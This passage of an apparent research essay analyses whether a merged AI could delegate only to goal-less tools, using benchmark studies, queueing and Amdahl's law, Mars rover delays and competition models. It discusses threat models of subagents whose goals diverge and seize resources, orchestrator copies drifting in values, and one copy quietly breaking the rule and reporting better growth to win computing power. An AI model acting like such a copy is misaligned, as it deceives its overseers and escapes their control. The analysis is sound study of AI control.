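### What an agent has to contain

Drexler thought that the advantage of a single agent was mostly an illusion, because the same division of labour would reappear inside it. An agent that could drive a car, prove a theorem and design a spacecraft would still need to coordinate those abilities. Self-improvement wouldn't be simpler inside an agent either, because the agent would have to contain everything AI research and development involves. The services could also use any breakthrough that made the agent possible.

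Drexler also doubted that a single training process was the best way for one system to learn everything. In one example, a self-driving car that learns only from driving may learn little about children who run after balls, because this is rare on roads. A separate model of how people behave could learn this from playgrounds, where it is common, and supply it to the car. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics might do better by calling on a separate system for mathematics than by having to discover the mathematics itself.

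Learning from experience doesn't have to happen inside each delegate either. Drexler pointed out that self-driving cars don't learn individually. The manufacturer trains one model on experience from the whole fleet, tests it, and sends it to every car. This partly answers the worry that tools that restart from a saved copy can't learn on the job. Suppose a fault strikes a pump once in 1,000 years on average. A controller that learned only from its own pump would probably never see the fault, but a merged AI with 10,000 pumps would record about ten cases a year and could retrain the controller for every pump.

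These points support specialisation and central learning more than they support delegating only to tools, since CAIS includes bounded agents. An agent may work better than a collection of tools with the same parts, because the agent's parts can share a memory. For example, an agent that has spent a month on the flooded mine can use what it learned in the first week without needing notes.

### Most of the computing goes into prediction

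In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different reason to expect a small loss of capability, comparing language models to forklifts. Barak is much weaker than a strength athlete who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but he is stronger than the athlete when he drives a forklift. A system can therefore be strong even if its strongest part has no aims. Barak thought the same was true of intelligence, because developers use nearly all of a language model's computing power (99.9% for models of that time, by his estimate) to train it to predict the next piece of text, and only the small remainder to turn the predictor into a chatbot or an agent.

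Barak's argument rests on how much training a large model needs. A predictor can take trillions of training steps because its data already exists, whereas a system that learns by acting has to wait for the result of each action. At one second per step, taken in sequence, Barak's figure of 3.6 trillion steps would take about 114,000 years.

Barak noted that the forklift's driver could itself be an AI. This fits a merged AI very well, since the orchestrator supplies the goals and large predictors supply most of the intelligence. But a component's share of the computing doesn't measure its share of the ability. A steering wheel is a tiny fraction of a forklift's weight, and the forklift is useless without it. The 99.9% share of computing is also out of date, because Barak was writing before developers began to put much more computing into reinforcement learning on long tasks. Barak also didn't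 claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits as agents.

### Whether the orchestrator can make every choice

A goal-directed orchestrator could supply much of what Gwern says tools lack. It can choose the next experiment, order more data, stop a line of research that isn't working, and decide how much computing power to use on a question. Tools would only make forecasts and suggest options.

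A commenter on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* proposed something similar: asking the reasoner for a good action at each point instead of a full plan. The commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews every hour of an AI's work and rates how well it seems to serve the long-term objective, much as the overseer does in MONA. The AI might then aim only at a good rating for that hour. The commenter granted that this might perform much worse than training on the final result, but thought this was unclear. Training on the final result has its own drawback, since each piece of feedback takes six months to arrive.

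Soares also considered a system that takes in observations as they happen and returns, one at a time, actions that nobody can understand. In practice, such a system is in control, and calling it an oracle, a system that only answers questions, doesn't make it any safer. So the orchestrator has to understand its options well enough to choose between them. Suppose the next step a tool recommends is worth 100 but the orchestrator can't tell why, and the best step it can evaluate is worth 80. It can take the second and lose 20% of the value, or take the first on trust and let the tool run the project. Human managers of very capable tools would face this choice all the time. A merged AI would face it less often, since it is probably about as capable as its tools in general, but a tool specialised in one branch of chemistry might still be far more capable there.

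The other limit is how many choices the orchestrator can make. Suppose it runs 20,000 projects that each need 1,000 choices a day, or 20 million in all, and has enough computing power to consider 5 million a day properly. If it had to consider every choice, it could run only a quarter of the projects. But for many choices, such as the next hole in the tunnel, a fixed rule works as well as careful thought. If rules can handle 80% of the choices, 4 million are left, which the orchestrator has enough computing power to consider. The restriction should therefore reduce capability only a little for routine work, but a lot for exploratory work, in which few choices follow a rule.

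The orchestrator could use more computing power to consider more choices, but that would leave less for the tools. If it runs many copies of itself to keep up, it relies on those copies being loyal, and the restriction would apply only to the delegates below them.

### Fixed workflows and agents on the same software problems

Software repair offers the closest thing to a direct comparison of tools with agents. In a fixed workflow, a developer decides the order of the steps in advance and a model only carries them out, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next.

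The best-known fixed workflow is Agentless, from 2024. It finds the part of the program that probably contains the bug, writes possible repairs, and tests them. It also has a model write several tests to reproduce the bug, runs them on the original program, and picks the best test. The model never decides what to do next. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) still cites Agentless as showing that three fixed stages fix bugs better than an agent's own planning.

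Later results don't support that as a general claim. Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, classified the systems that people had submitted to SWE-bench by mid-2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked problems, they looked at 99 entries, 16 of which were too poorly documented to classify. The other 83 fixed the following shares of the problems:

| Arrangement | Entries | Median | Best |
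|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, no agents | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Fixed steps, one agent inside | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Fixed steps, several agents inside | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| Flexible plan, one agent | 10 | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Flexible plan, several agents | 15 | 40.6% | 74.4% |
| No set plan, one agent | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| No set plan, several agents | 4 | 54.5% | 62.2% |

The 50.8% was a later version of Agentless. The gap of more than 20 percentage points between entries with and without agents may partly reflect the models they used. Many of the workflows without agents were early ones with weak models, while the best autonomous agent used Claude 4 Opus, which came out in May 2025. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 problems, workflows without agents had a slightly higher median than single autonomous agents, at 27.3% against 24.8%, and Martinez and Franch found no statistically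 significant difference between the arrangements there.

A few entries do share a model, including two on Verified that used Claude 3. One, a simple workflow that looked up relevant files and then wrote a repair, fixed 7% of the problems. The other, SWE-agent, lets the model choose each command and see the result, and it fixed 18.2%. Comparing entries that share a model is the right approach, but this comparison is lopsided because the workflow, unlike Agentless, never tested its repairs.

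The best entry overall used agents within a fixed order of steps, which CAIS would allow but the tool-only restriction would not. PatchPilot, which extends Agentless, reached 64.6% partly by having a model write a script to reproduce the bug, run it, and revise it until it worked. An orchestrator could run that loop itself by calling the model afresh for each revision. So some of the agents' advantage in the table comes from seeing results and trying again, which the restriction permits.

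*A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) finds that fixed workflows also make costs easier to control and results easier to reproduce, but that deeper analysis must be "triggered selectively" to avoid wasted work. An orchestrator could decide when a bug needs deeper analysis, but these workflows don't have one, so their scores probably understate what the same models could do as tools of a merged AI. Researchers also haven't agreed on which approach is better. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey from November 2026, describes workflows and agents as complementary.

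### One agent or a central coordinator

The most careful experiments hold the model fixed but ask a different question. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with several kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, and gave every arrangement the same instructions, the same software tools and a matched computing budget. In one kind of team, a central coordinator divided up the work, checked the results and combined them. Averaged over the models, the success rates were:

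| Kind of work | Single agent | Central coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

These results show what happens when a centre has to divide a job and combine the answers, which the restriction would also require. They don't compare tools with agents, because the teams consisted of agents.

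Financial analysis is easy to split among workers, since one can read regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Crafting is hard to split because each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third worker did anything necessary. Kim and colleagues attribute the general problem to coordination overhead. A single agent has everything it has seen in one memory, while a team has to compress that into messages.

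Some of these losses reflect poor management, because a capable orchestrator wouldn't assign three workers to a job with one necessary step. Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. The software result covers 160 attempts (eight models with 20 problems each), so the gap between 52% and 51% amounts to two or three repairs.

The crafting result is a bigger problem for the restriction, because a merged AI couldn't give that job to a subagent. If its work were an even mix of these six kinds, it would succeed about 44% of the time with central coordination throughout, and about 50% of the time if it could pick the better arrangement for each kind. It could recover the difference by doing the step-by-step jobs itself, because it is an agent too, but this would use up the capacity it needs for other choices.

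Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a job. If that pattern holds for stronger models, dividing work will help less often as models improve. The study offers only weak evidence that central checking helps teams succeed. By one measure, independent workers whose results nobody checked amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator, but this measure didn't predict success once the researchers accounted for other factors.

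### A search with a model that keeps no memory

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is closer to a tool-only system. DeepMind called it a coding agent, but the language model inside it only proposes improvements to programs. An outer program stores candidate programs with their scores and gives a few to the model to improve. It then runs and scores the new program, and keeps it if it is good enough. The stored programs serve as the system's memory, so the model doesn't need to retain earlier attempts.

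This was enough to find a new result in mathematics. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to use only 48 when the entries are complex numbers. A search can therefore build each attempt on the best earlier ones, even though each call to the model ends when it returns an answer.

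AlphaEvolve depends on quick, automatic scoring. A computer can count the multiplications in a method and check its answer in moments, but nobody can score a theory about a flooded mine thousands of times a day. The result also doesn't show whether an agent using the same model would have found the method sooner or a better one.

None of these comparisons isolates the restriction's effect on capability. An experiment that did would give two systems the same model and the same computing budget. In one, an agent would receive a whole project and keep its own memory. In the other, a capable orchestrator would make every decision between calls and start the model afresh for each call. The projects would have to be long enough that the notes passed between calls start to leave out information, and some would have to be as hard to divide as the crafting jobs.

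## How much speed the restriction costs

Comparisons of capability leave out the time that tools spend waiting. Under the tool-only restriction, a tool that finishes its task can't decide what to do next, so that line of work stops until the orchestrator has processed the result and sent out a new task.

### From a human in the loop to a fast AI

Gwern raised this objection to tools that serve people. In an example from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a human overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the time each decision takes. However fast the algorithm becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now. As the algorithm improves, the firm gains more by removing the human.

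Replacing the human with a fast AI removes most of this delay. Suppose each trade takes one second, split equally between the human and the algorithm. Even if the algorithm took no time at all, the human would limit trading to 2 times its present speed. An orchestrator that decides in half a millisecond raises that limit to 2,000 times. But if the orchestrator is 6,000 kilometres from the exchange, light takes 40 milliseconds to make the round trip, and the limit falls to about 25 times.

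The orchestrator also has to serve far more than one trading desk. Suppose it can make 1,000 decisions a second on average, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue,

average time to an answer = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 900 requests a second, an answer takes 10 milliseconds on average. With 990 it takes 100 milliseconds, and with 999 it takes a second. A merged AI therefore has to leave some of its orchestrator's capacity idle or accept long waits.

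A busy orchestrator might also stop thinking about what it approves. Gwern saw signs of this in the US drone programme, where heavy workloads seemed to be leading human controllers to approve decisions without scrutiny. If the orchestrator shortened its queue by accepting whatever its tools recommended, the tools would be choosing their own next tasks.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers have known about this kind of bottleneck since the 1960s. Amdahl (1967) was sceptical of machines built from many processors because about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and most of it seemed to have to run in sequence. Even if designers halved the housekeeping, it would limit a machine to about five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. Amdahl concluded that effort put into parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up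 by nearly as much.

The 1967 paper had no equations, but the argument became Amdahl's law. If *s* is the share of the work that the orchestrator does centrally, and *n* is the number of tools that share the rest equally,

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With 1,000 tools and a central share s of 5%, the system works about 20 times as fast as a single worker. With s = 0.5%, it works about 167 times as fast. When s is 5%, adding more tools hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would give a speedup of only 20. Halving s to 2.5% would nearly double the speed.

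*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts the law to AI agents by adding an efficiency factor for coordination, partly because agents coordinate in natural language, which is less precise than the signals between processors. If that factor is 0.8, 1,000 tools do the work of 800. The speedup falls from 167 to 160 when s = 0.5% and barely changes when s = 5%. A merged AI could avoid some of this loss by using fixed data formats, but it would gain little while the centre is the bottleneck.

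Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that people who get more processors usually take on bigger jobs. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics simulations ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors. Their sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so Amdahl's law would have allowed speedups of only about 110 to 200. The sequential part, such as loading the program, didn't grow when the researchers made the simulations more detailed. If central work takes 5% of the running time and 1,000 tools are busy for the other 95%, the system does about 950 times as much as one worker could in the same time.

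How much speed a merged AI loses by delegating only to tools depends on whether extra work requires extra decisions. A single decision may keep 1,000 tools busy simulating a flood in finer detail, so Gustafson's figure is the better guide in that case. But running 1,000 different mines requires roughly 1,000 times as many decisions as running one, so Amdahl's law applies in full.

### How long present systems wait

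Waiting also depends on which steps need the results of others. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) gives a formula for a round in which an orchestrator sends out several independent subtasks and waits for them all:

time for the round = time for the slowest subtask + time to synchronise

If five tools work in parallel on subtasks that take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20 minutes, and synchronising takes 1 minute, the round lasts 21 minutes. Doing the subtasks in sequence would take 32 minutes, so using five tools makes the work only about 1.5 times as fast. An orchestrator could avoid some of the waiting by responding to each result as it arrives, but it can't start a step that depends on the slowest subtask until that subtask finishes.

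In today's systems, the orchestrator probably accounts for little of the delay. Systems that operate a computer for the user already take 10 to 60 minutes per task, according to *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), having the orchestrator reason before answering added 8% to the time per query, while having the subagents do so added 77%. The orchestrator's reasoning also improved the results more. With it on, the score on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, stayed between 23.0 and 23.6 whether the subagents had 1.7 billion parameters or 32 billion.

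These experiments used agents, and an orchestrator that handles one query at a time has no queue. But they suggest that returning decisions to the centre would slow the system only slightly as long as each delegated task takes minutes. This could change as tools get faster. If a tool call takes 99 seconds and the decision after it takes 1 second, making the tools 100 times faster without speeding up the orchestrator would leave the two taking about equally long. The orchestrator would then hold up the work, as Gwern's human trader does.

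### Copying the orchestrator

A merged AI could shorten the queue by running several orchestrators. If *m* copies share the central work evenly,

speedup = 1 / (s/m + (1 − s)/n)

With s = 5% and 1,000 tools, going from one copy to ten raises the speedup from about 20 to about 168. But some decisions have to be made in one place, such as how to divide a limited supply of steel among all the mines. If these decisions make up 1% of all the work, and the copies share the other 4%, the speedup is only about 67.

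Copies also have to keep each other informed. *SquidAgent* (2026) reports that systems of AI agents working in parallel often fall short of the expected speedup and can be slower than working in sequence. One reason is that workers repeat exploration the orchestrator has already done, because it can't hand over its planning state without overhead. An exact copy would start with that state, but the copies would begin to differ as soon as they handled different projects. They would then have to explain complicated plans to each other, which is the difficulty Shah worried about in large companies.

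Sharing out the requests is easier. Gwern mentions a queueing theory result that sending each job to the better of two queues, instead of to one at random, greatly reduces the longest expected delay. Comparing three or more queues adds much less. A fixed rule can choose the queue, so the merged AI wouldn't need another agent to manage the queues.

The larger problem is that each copy is itself a delegate. A copy in charge of the northern mines picks its next task by how well it expects the task to serve the compromise goal, so it is a subagent even if every system below it is a tool.

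Several copies in one building seem no more separate than the processors in one computer if they share a memory and compare their decisions every few milliseconds. This comparison is much less convincing if a copy works alone for a month, since its information and perhaps its values can change in that time.

Copying therefore weakens the restriction but doesn't make it pointless. Ten identical copies that the merged AI checks against each other and replaces every day should be easier to keep loyal than 10,000 specialised subagents.

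### Signal delay on Mars and beyond

More copies at the centre don't help when the work is far away. A question to Mars and its answer take 6 to 44 minutes, based on figures in NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. In the European Space Agency's *Adventures in time (and space)* (2020), one of the agency's engineers compares flying its Mars Express orbiter to communicating by letter, because any reply is out of date when it arrives. For routine operations, controllers send a spacecraft sequences of commands that keep it running for days or even weeks.

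This suits an orbiter, whose path is predictable, but a rover comes across rocks that nobody on Earth has seen. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA's Perseverance rover had driven more than 42.3 kilometres on Mars by December 2025, over 90% of it autonomously. In its main driving mode, the rover maps the ground ahead with its cameras, steers around hazards and keeps out of zones that people have marked in advance.

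In the spring of 2024, Perseverance reached terrain too complex for its navigation software. For about two months, people on Earth planned each drive only as far as they could safely see. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 43 metres per Martian day for those drives, compared with about 130 metres when the rover navigated for itself. Some of the gap must be due to the terrain. But over the whole mission, the rover drove at similar speeds with and without self-navigation, so the main loss was probably in how far it could go before stopping for new instructions.

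Putting an AI in charge on Earth doesn't remove this delay. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models planned two routes for Perseverance, a job that human planners normally do, and the rover drove 210 and 246 metres. Engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them to Mars, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover still had to evaluate possible paths itself as it drove.

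Navigation software that compares paths by where they lead is a small, bounded agent, like the driving agent in a delivery van. CAIS would allow it, but the tool-only restriction wouldn't. Suppose the restriction meant that a rover on Mars had to ask an orchestrator on Earth for a new path every 5 metres, and each exchange took 20 minutes. A 130-metre drive takes about 1.4 hours at Perseverance's usual speed. The 26 exchanges would add 8.7 hours, so the drive would take about seven times as long.

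Farther away, asking takes too long for most purposes. NASA calculated that Voyager 1 would be one light-day from Earth on November 18, 2026, so a question and answer now take two days. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.24 light-years away, so a round trip would take about 8.5 years. A merged AI on Earth could run a mine there only by sending a plan in advance or a delegate that holds the goal. A copy of its orchestrator could work there using only tools, but Earth would learn about any drift in the copy's values more than four years late, and a correction would take just as long to arrive.

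### Fast responses in an approved plan

Drexler argued that people needn't hand over important decisions to keep up with fast events. Speed matters most in tactical choices, such as guiding a missile or making a trade, and AI systems will tend to take direct control of those. In strategic choices, quality matters more than speed, and there is usually time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one quickly.

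A strategy can also include fast responses that someone has approved in advance. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for an immediate counterstrike. Surprises would probably rarely require a new strategy faster than a person could choose one, especially if that person had already had very good strategic advice.

Drexler similarly argued that a person who participates in each step of a research process may slow it down, but that people can set its objectives or monitor it for danger from outside. An orchestrator could likewise set the objective for a million simulations and check the results, as long as a fixed program chooses which simulation to run next. The outer program in AlphaEvolve does something like this.

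The strategic half of the argument is even stronger for a merged AI, which can think through a strategy much faster than a person. The tactical half applies less easily, because the systems that take direct control in Drexler's account may be agents. Under the restriction, fast responses have to come from a conditional plan, in which the orchestrator chooses in advance how to respond to certain events and a simple controller carries out each response.

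Choosing every response in advance works well when few distinctions matter. If a pump has ten sensors with three possible readings each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and the orchestrator could choose a response to each. With 40 sensors the list becomes far too long, which was Soares's objection to writing a whole plan in advance. Simple rules may still be enough, since "run the pump when the water passes this mark" covers every combination of the other readings. But if the right response depends on many readings at once, nobody can list the responses. The practical solution is a program that predicts what each response would do and picks the best, which makes it a local agent even if the orchestrator calls it a plan.

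Perseverance has moved some way in this direction. Until October 2023, it followed a fixed schedule that allowed time for the worst case. It then began using an onboard planner that decides when to start each activity, within limits that people set. The planner can delay or drop activities, but it doesn't create new ones. On one cold day, part of the robotic arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than predicted. Verma and colleagues explain that the old system would have reported a fault, whereas the new one waited and saved two rounds of planning on Earth. The planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in about a year.

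Conditional plans fail when something happens that the planners didn't foresee. In late 2024, the rover crossed ground so featureless that its cameras couldn't track its movement, and two drives ended in faults. For the next drive, as Maimone and colleagues recount, planners switched off the usual protection and required the tracking to succeed only once every 20 metres. They knew from the rover's design that it could still free itself after spinning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The new rule arrived eight days after the first of the two faulted drives, whereas an agent on Mars that understood the rover as well as the planners did might have worked it out in minutes.

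Training a controller on past cases doesn't fully solve this. Gwern notes that a Go program trained only on human games can mishandle simple tactics so bad that no human would play them. Likewise, a tool may be safe in the sense of having no goals and still do something foolish when conditions aren't routine.

The plan could tell the controller to stop and ask whenever no rule applies, though stopping may be dangerous. The time lost depends on the controller's distance from the AI. Suppose a mine needs 200 decisions a day and its plan covers all but 1 in 10,000, so the controller has to ask about once every 50 days. On Mars, the mine would lose at most 44 minutes each time. Near Proxima Centauri, it would work for about 50 days and then wait 8.5 years for an answer, so it would be running less than 2% of the time.

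### Which work loses the most speed

The loss depends on how long a piece of work can continue before it needs another decision. If it runs for a time *t* between decisions and waits a time *d* for each one, it takes 1 + d/t times as long as it would without waiting. The following figures are illustrative and assume that the orchestrator makes every decision:

| Work | Time between decisions | Wait for each decision | Total time compared with no waiting |
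|---|---|---|---|
| Flood simulation, near the orchestrator | 10 hours | 0.1 seconds | 1.00 times |
| Software repair, near the orchestrator | 5 minutes | 0.1 seconds | 1.00 times |
| Driving on Mars | 3.3 minutes | 20 minutes | 7.1 times |
| Trading, 6,000 km from the orchestrator | 1 millisecond | 40 milliseconds | 41 times |

Long calculations, large searches with automatic scoring, and most design work therefore lose almost no speed, provided the queue at the centre stays short. Fast or distant work can also keep most of its speed if it is routine. If fixed rules handled 99% of the decisions on the Mars drive, the drive would take only about 6% longer than it would with no waiting.

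The restriction slows work most when the work is fast-paced or far away and also unpredictable, such as exploring new terrain or handling an emergency at a remote site. A contest with a rival may be the worst case. A rival can deliberately cause the great surprises that Drexler expected to be rare, by looking for situations the plan doesn't cover. If the rival accepts the risks of faster subagents, it can also act again before the orchestrator's answer arrives.

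## Whether competition would wear the restriction away

A rival that accepts the risks of subagents may grow faster than a merged AI that delegates only to tools. The merged AI might then face pressure to drop the restriction, even if the restriction serves its goal well. The strength of that pressure depends mostly on what rivals can take from the merged AI and how much they lose to their own subagents.

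### Why tool use might be unstable

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern called the use of tools a "highly unstable equilibrium", meaning that a small departure from it tends to grow. In Gwern's view, if every firm uses tools and one switches to agents, that firm gains an advantage because agents are better both at acting and at learning and reasoning. Its competitors then have to switch or lose business. Somebody will always be willing to go first because people's preferences differ. Laws, fear of rare disasters, and worries about many agents failing together may delay the change, but Gwern expected the pressure to switch to remain.

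Gwern illustrates this with advanced chess, in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people let the program do most of the playing and helped by picking among its suggestions. From about 2007, the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare the program's openings. A merged AI's orchestrator is in a better position than those players because it can improve along with its tools. It would become the weak member of the team only in fields where a specialised tool is far better than it is.

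In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai gave a different reason to expect agents to outcompete services. Dai argued that a strongly self-modifying agent would improve faster than an economy of services with the same resources, because it would lose nothing to principal-agent problems while researching how to improve itself.

Dai's argument is a good one against services with conflicting goals, but a merged AI that uses only tools has no such conflicts, because it is already a unified agent and its tools have no goals. The argument therefore gives it no reason to replace tools with subagents whose goals might diverge. It does give the merged AI a reason to worry about a rival staffed by loyal copies, which would avoid the same conflicts and need fewer instructions.

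Richard Ngo expected unified agents that maximise without limit to eventually overtake a superintelligence made of services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves. Ngo also warned against relying on global coordination to stop people from building them. A commenter saw no reason why agents would try harder, and suggested that services with enough of a head start could build systems to control new agents, much as governments control most people today. A merged AI's orchestrator can pursue self-improvement as hard as any other agent, so of Ngo's two reasons, only the one about structure counts against the restriction.

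Shulman described the harshest competition, in which software copies of human brains would multiply until their wages barely covered the rent on their hardware. A group with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the others for computing power, and the others could no longer afford to run. Shulman expected the winners to be the self-sacrificing groups, or "superorganisms". Such a group could save a copy of a worker at its most productive moment and start every short job from it, which might multiply output several times. It could also test different teaching methods on millions of copies and build the next generation from the best.

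A country could ban such groups, but the ban would slow its growth. If economies doubled every few weeks, as Shulman supposed they might, a country without a ban could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then drop their bans, or the leading country might disarm them. Shulman thought a "singleton", some form of global governance able to control the competition, could prevent this.

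Superorganisms win because their members are loyal, so their success also supports using loyal copies more than it supports using subagents with their own goals. But Shulman also warned that competitors might adopt changes that raise productivity at the risk of altering their values, because those who refused would fall behind. A merged AI that began using subagents would be making this kind of change.

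### Whether slower competitors disappear

Drexler denied that competition calls for general, self-modifying agents. If a collection of services can disarm an opponent or design a spacecraft as well as an agent can, an army or a company has no practical reason to take on the agent's extra risk. He concluded that if safety doesn't slow development much, unsafe development is best seen as a problem of bad actors.

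Yet Drexler also thought it likely that somebody would build such agents "unless actively prevented". Many people want to build them, and advanced services would make that easier. The two positions are compatible, since an enthusiast may build an agent that offers no commercial advantage. A merged AI might therefore have to deal with other people's agents even if competition never forced it to use its own. Drexler's argument is also only a partial defence of the tool-only restriction, because it leaves room for bounded agents.

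Shah questioned whether competition selects for efficiency. In the 2019 exchange, Dai had suggested that countries would feel pressure to let one AGI run their whole economy, because those that refused would be less efficient. Shah agreed that direct military competition would create such pressure, but asked what would make an inefficient country disappear without it. Voters might choose a new government, Shah added, but governments would then be competing to please voters rather than to be efficient.

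Dai answered that countries ultimately compete for influence over how the universe turns out, and that the inefficient ones would survive with less and less control over resources. Shah replied that this would change what governments do only if they thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this argument, and were sure enough of it to act. Governments would need this foresight because inefficient countries would survive, whereas natural selection works without foresight by eliminating the losers.

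Dai then admitted oversimplifying. The contest for the universe would come last, when everyone could see the stakes. Before that, domestic politics, rivalry for power and prestige, and war would all push countries the same way. Dai was willing to ignore any country that held out and fell far behind, since it would have little influence on the future.

Dai also cited as a precedent the many people in the West who wanted to switch to central planning when it looked for a while as if the Soviet Union's planned economy might outperform Western markets. Dai acknowledged that this example is also a warning about predicting the future from theory. People can abandon a system because they wrongly expect it to lose.

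Shah's objection is strong for governments but weaker for a merged AI, which would have the foresight Shah doubted governments had. It could respond to a threat decades before losing anything. But it could also work out when being slower would do it no harm, and then it would have no reason to respond.

### One-off losses and repeated losses

A simple example, with purely illustrative numbers, shows what the outcome depends on. Tool users and agent users start with equal holdings. Tool users grow 9% a period and agent users 10%. Let *L* be the share of their holdings that agent users lose once, at the start, through goal divergence, and let *d* be the share they lose every period. After *t* periods,

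tool users hold 1.09ᵗ
agent users hold (1 − L) · (1.10 · (1 − d))ᵗ

If agent users lose 30% only once, they are ahead after about 40 periods. If they lose a share d every period, they can stay ahead only if 1.10 · (1 − d) is greater than 1.09, which requires d to be below about 0.9%. Above that, they fall behind and never catch up, even with no loss at the start.

| Loss through divergence | Agent users' holdings after 100 periods, as a multiple of tool users' |
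|---|---|
| 30% once | 1.7 |
| 0.5% every period | 1.5 |
| 1% every period | 0.9 |
| 2% every period | 0.3 |

The 0.9% loss is a share of everything the agent users own, so it takes away a tenth of their gain in each period, cutting their growth from 10% to 9%. Using subagents would therefore have no advantage if they kept slightly more than a tenth of each period's growth for their own purposes.

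The benefit of subagents can also be one-off or cumulative, a distinction Shulman drew between the ways superorganisms could raise productivity. Suppose subagents doubled a merged AI's holdings once but didn't make them grow any faster. A loss of 0.5% every period would cancel that gain in about 138 periods.

One-off and repeated losses both seem possible. A subagent might waste a large budget once, after which the merged AI corrects the fault in every copy. Or subagents might favour their own projects in every budget.

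The loss could also grow if subagents build successors whose goals drift further. Suppose the loss is 0.1% in the first period, 0.2% in the second, and so on. The agent users pull ahead for nine periods, until they hold about 4% more than the tool users, but by the 18th period they are behind. A merged AI that looked at its rivals in the ninth period would see only their lead, and might copy them just before that lead began to shrink.

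### A merged AI without rivals

If a merged AI has no rivals, nobody can exploit its slowness to take its resources, and Shah's objection applies in full. The remaining pressure on the restriction comes from the AI's own wish to grow faster.

The AI may have little wish to grow faster if it cares about the distant future. Suppose it can grow a millionfold before it runs out of resources within reach, and will then use them for 10,000 periods. If it grows at 9% using only tools, it reaches the limit after about 160 periods, compared with about 145 if it grows at 10% using subagents. Using only tools therefore delays it by 15 periods out of 10,000 and loses about 0.15% of the value. Switching to subagents would be worse if it added more than about a 0.15% chance that they would permanently take everything. Subagents could also become rivals, which the AI doesn't currently have.

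An impatient AI would judge this differently. If its goal gives each period 1% less weight than the one before, a 15-period delay reduces the value by about 14%. The founders' compromise goal would determine how patient the AI is, so the founders could make the restriction more or less durable without mentioning tools.

Competition can also arise inside a merged AI. Suppose ten copies of the orchestrator each run a region, and one lets its mining controllers choose their own next steps and then reports faster growth. If the centre gives more computing power to the copies with the best results, it rewards the one that broke the rule. Other copies might then do the same, without any of them deciding to abandon the restriction. To prevent this, the centre would have to check how each copy got its results before rewarding it.

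### A merged AI among rivals

Rivals that can attack, or seize mines and computers, create the kind of selection Shah described. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a similar process among states. States that adopt technologies that increase their wealth and power tend to survive and expand, while those that resist tend to lose influence or disappear. Sustained rivalry therefore favours such technologies whether or not they are good for people.

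A merged AI might begin with a large lead, since it combines the resources of several AIs. If it starts at ten times the size of a rival and grows 9% per period while the rival grows 10%, the rival needs about 250 periods to catch up. In an economy that doubles every four weeks, each period lasts about four days, so the merged AI would have a little under three years to bring the rival into the merger, agree on limits with it, or disarm it. If the merged AI had no initial lead but the rival had lost 30% of its resources to its subagents, the merged AI would have about five months.

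Having many rivals makes the problem worse, even if using subagents is a bad bet on average. Suppose 100 rivals start at the merged AI's size and grow 10% a period, but each has a 2% chance every period of losing everything to its subagents. After 100 periods, only about 13 are left, and together they hold a third of what 100 tool users would have held. But each survivor is about 2.5 times as large as the merged AI.

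A merged AI is most likely to relax the restriction in this situation, but it needn't do so everywhere. It could allow bounded agents where a contest depends on reacting quickly, such as the defence of a remote site, and still use only tools for research and design. It could also run more copies of its orchestrator. Both would depart from the strict rule, but much less than handing whole projects to subagents would.

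### Founders who agreed to the restriction

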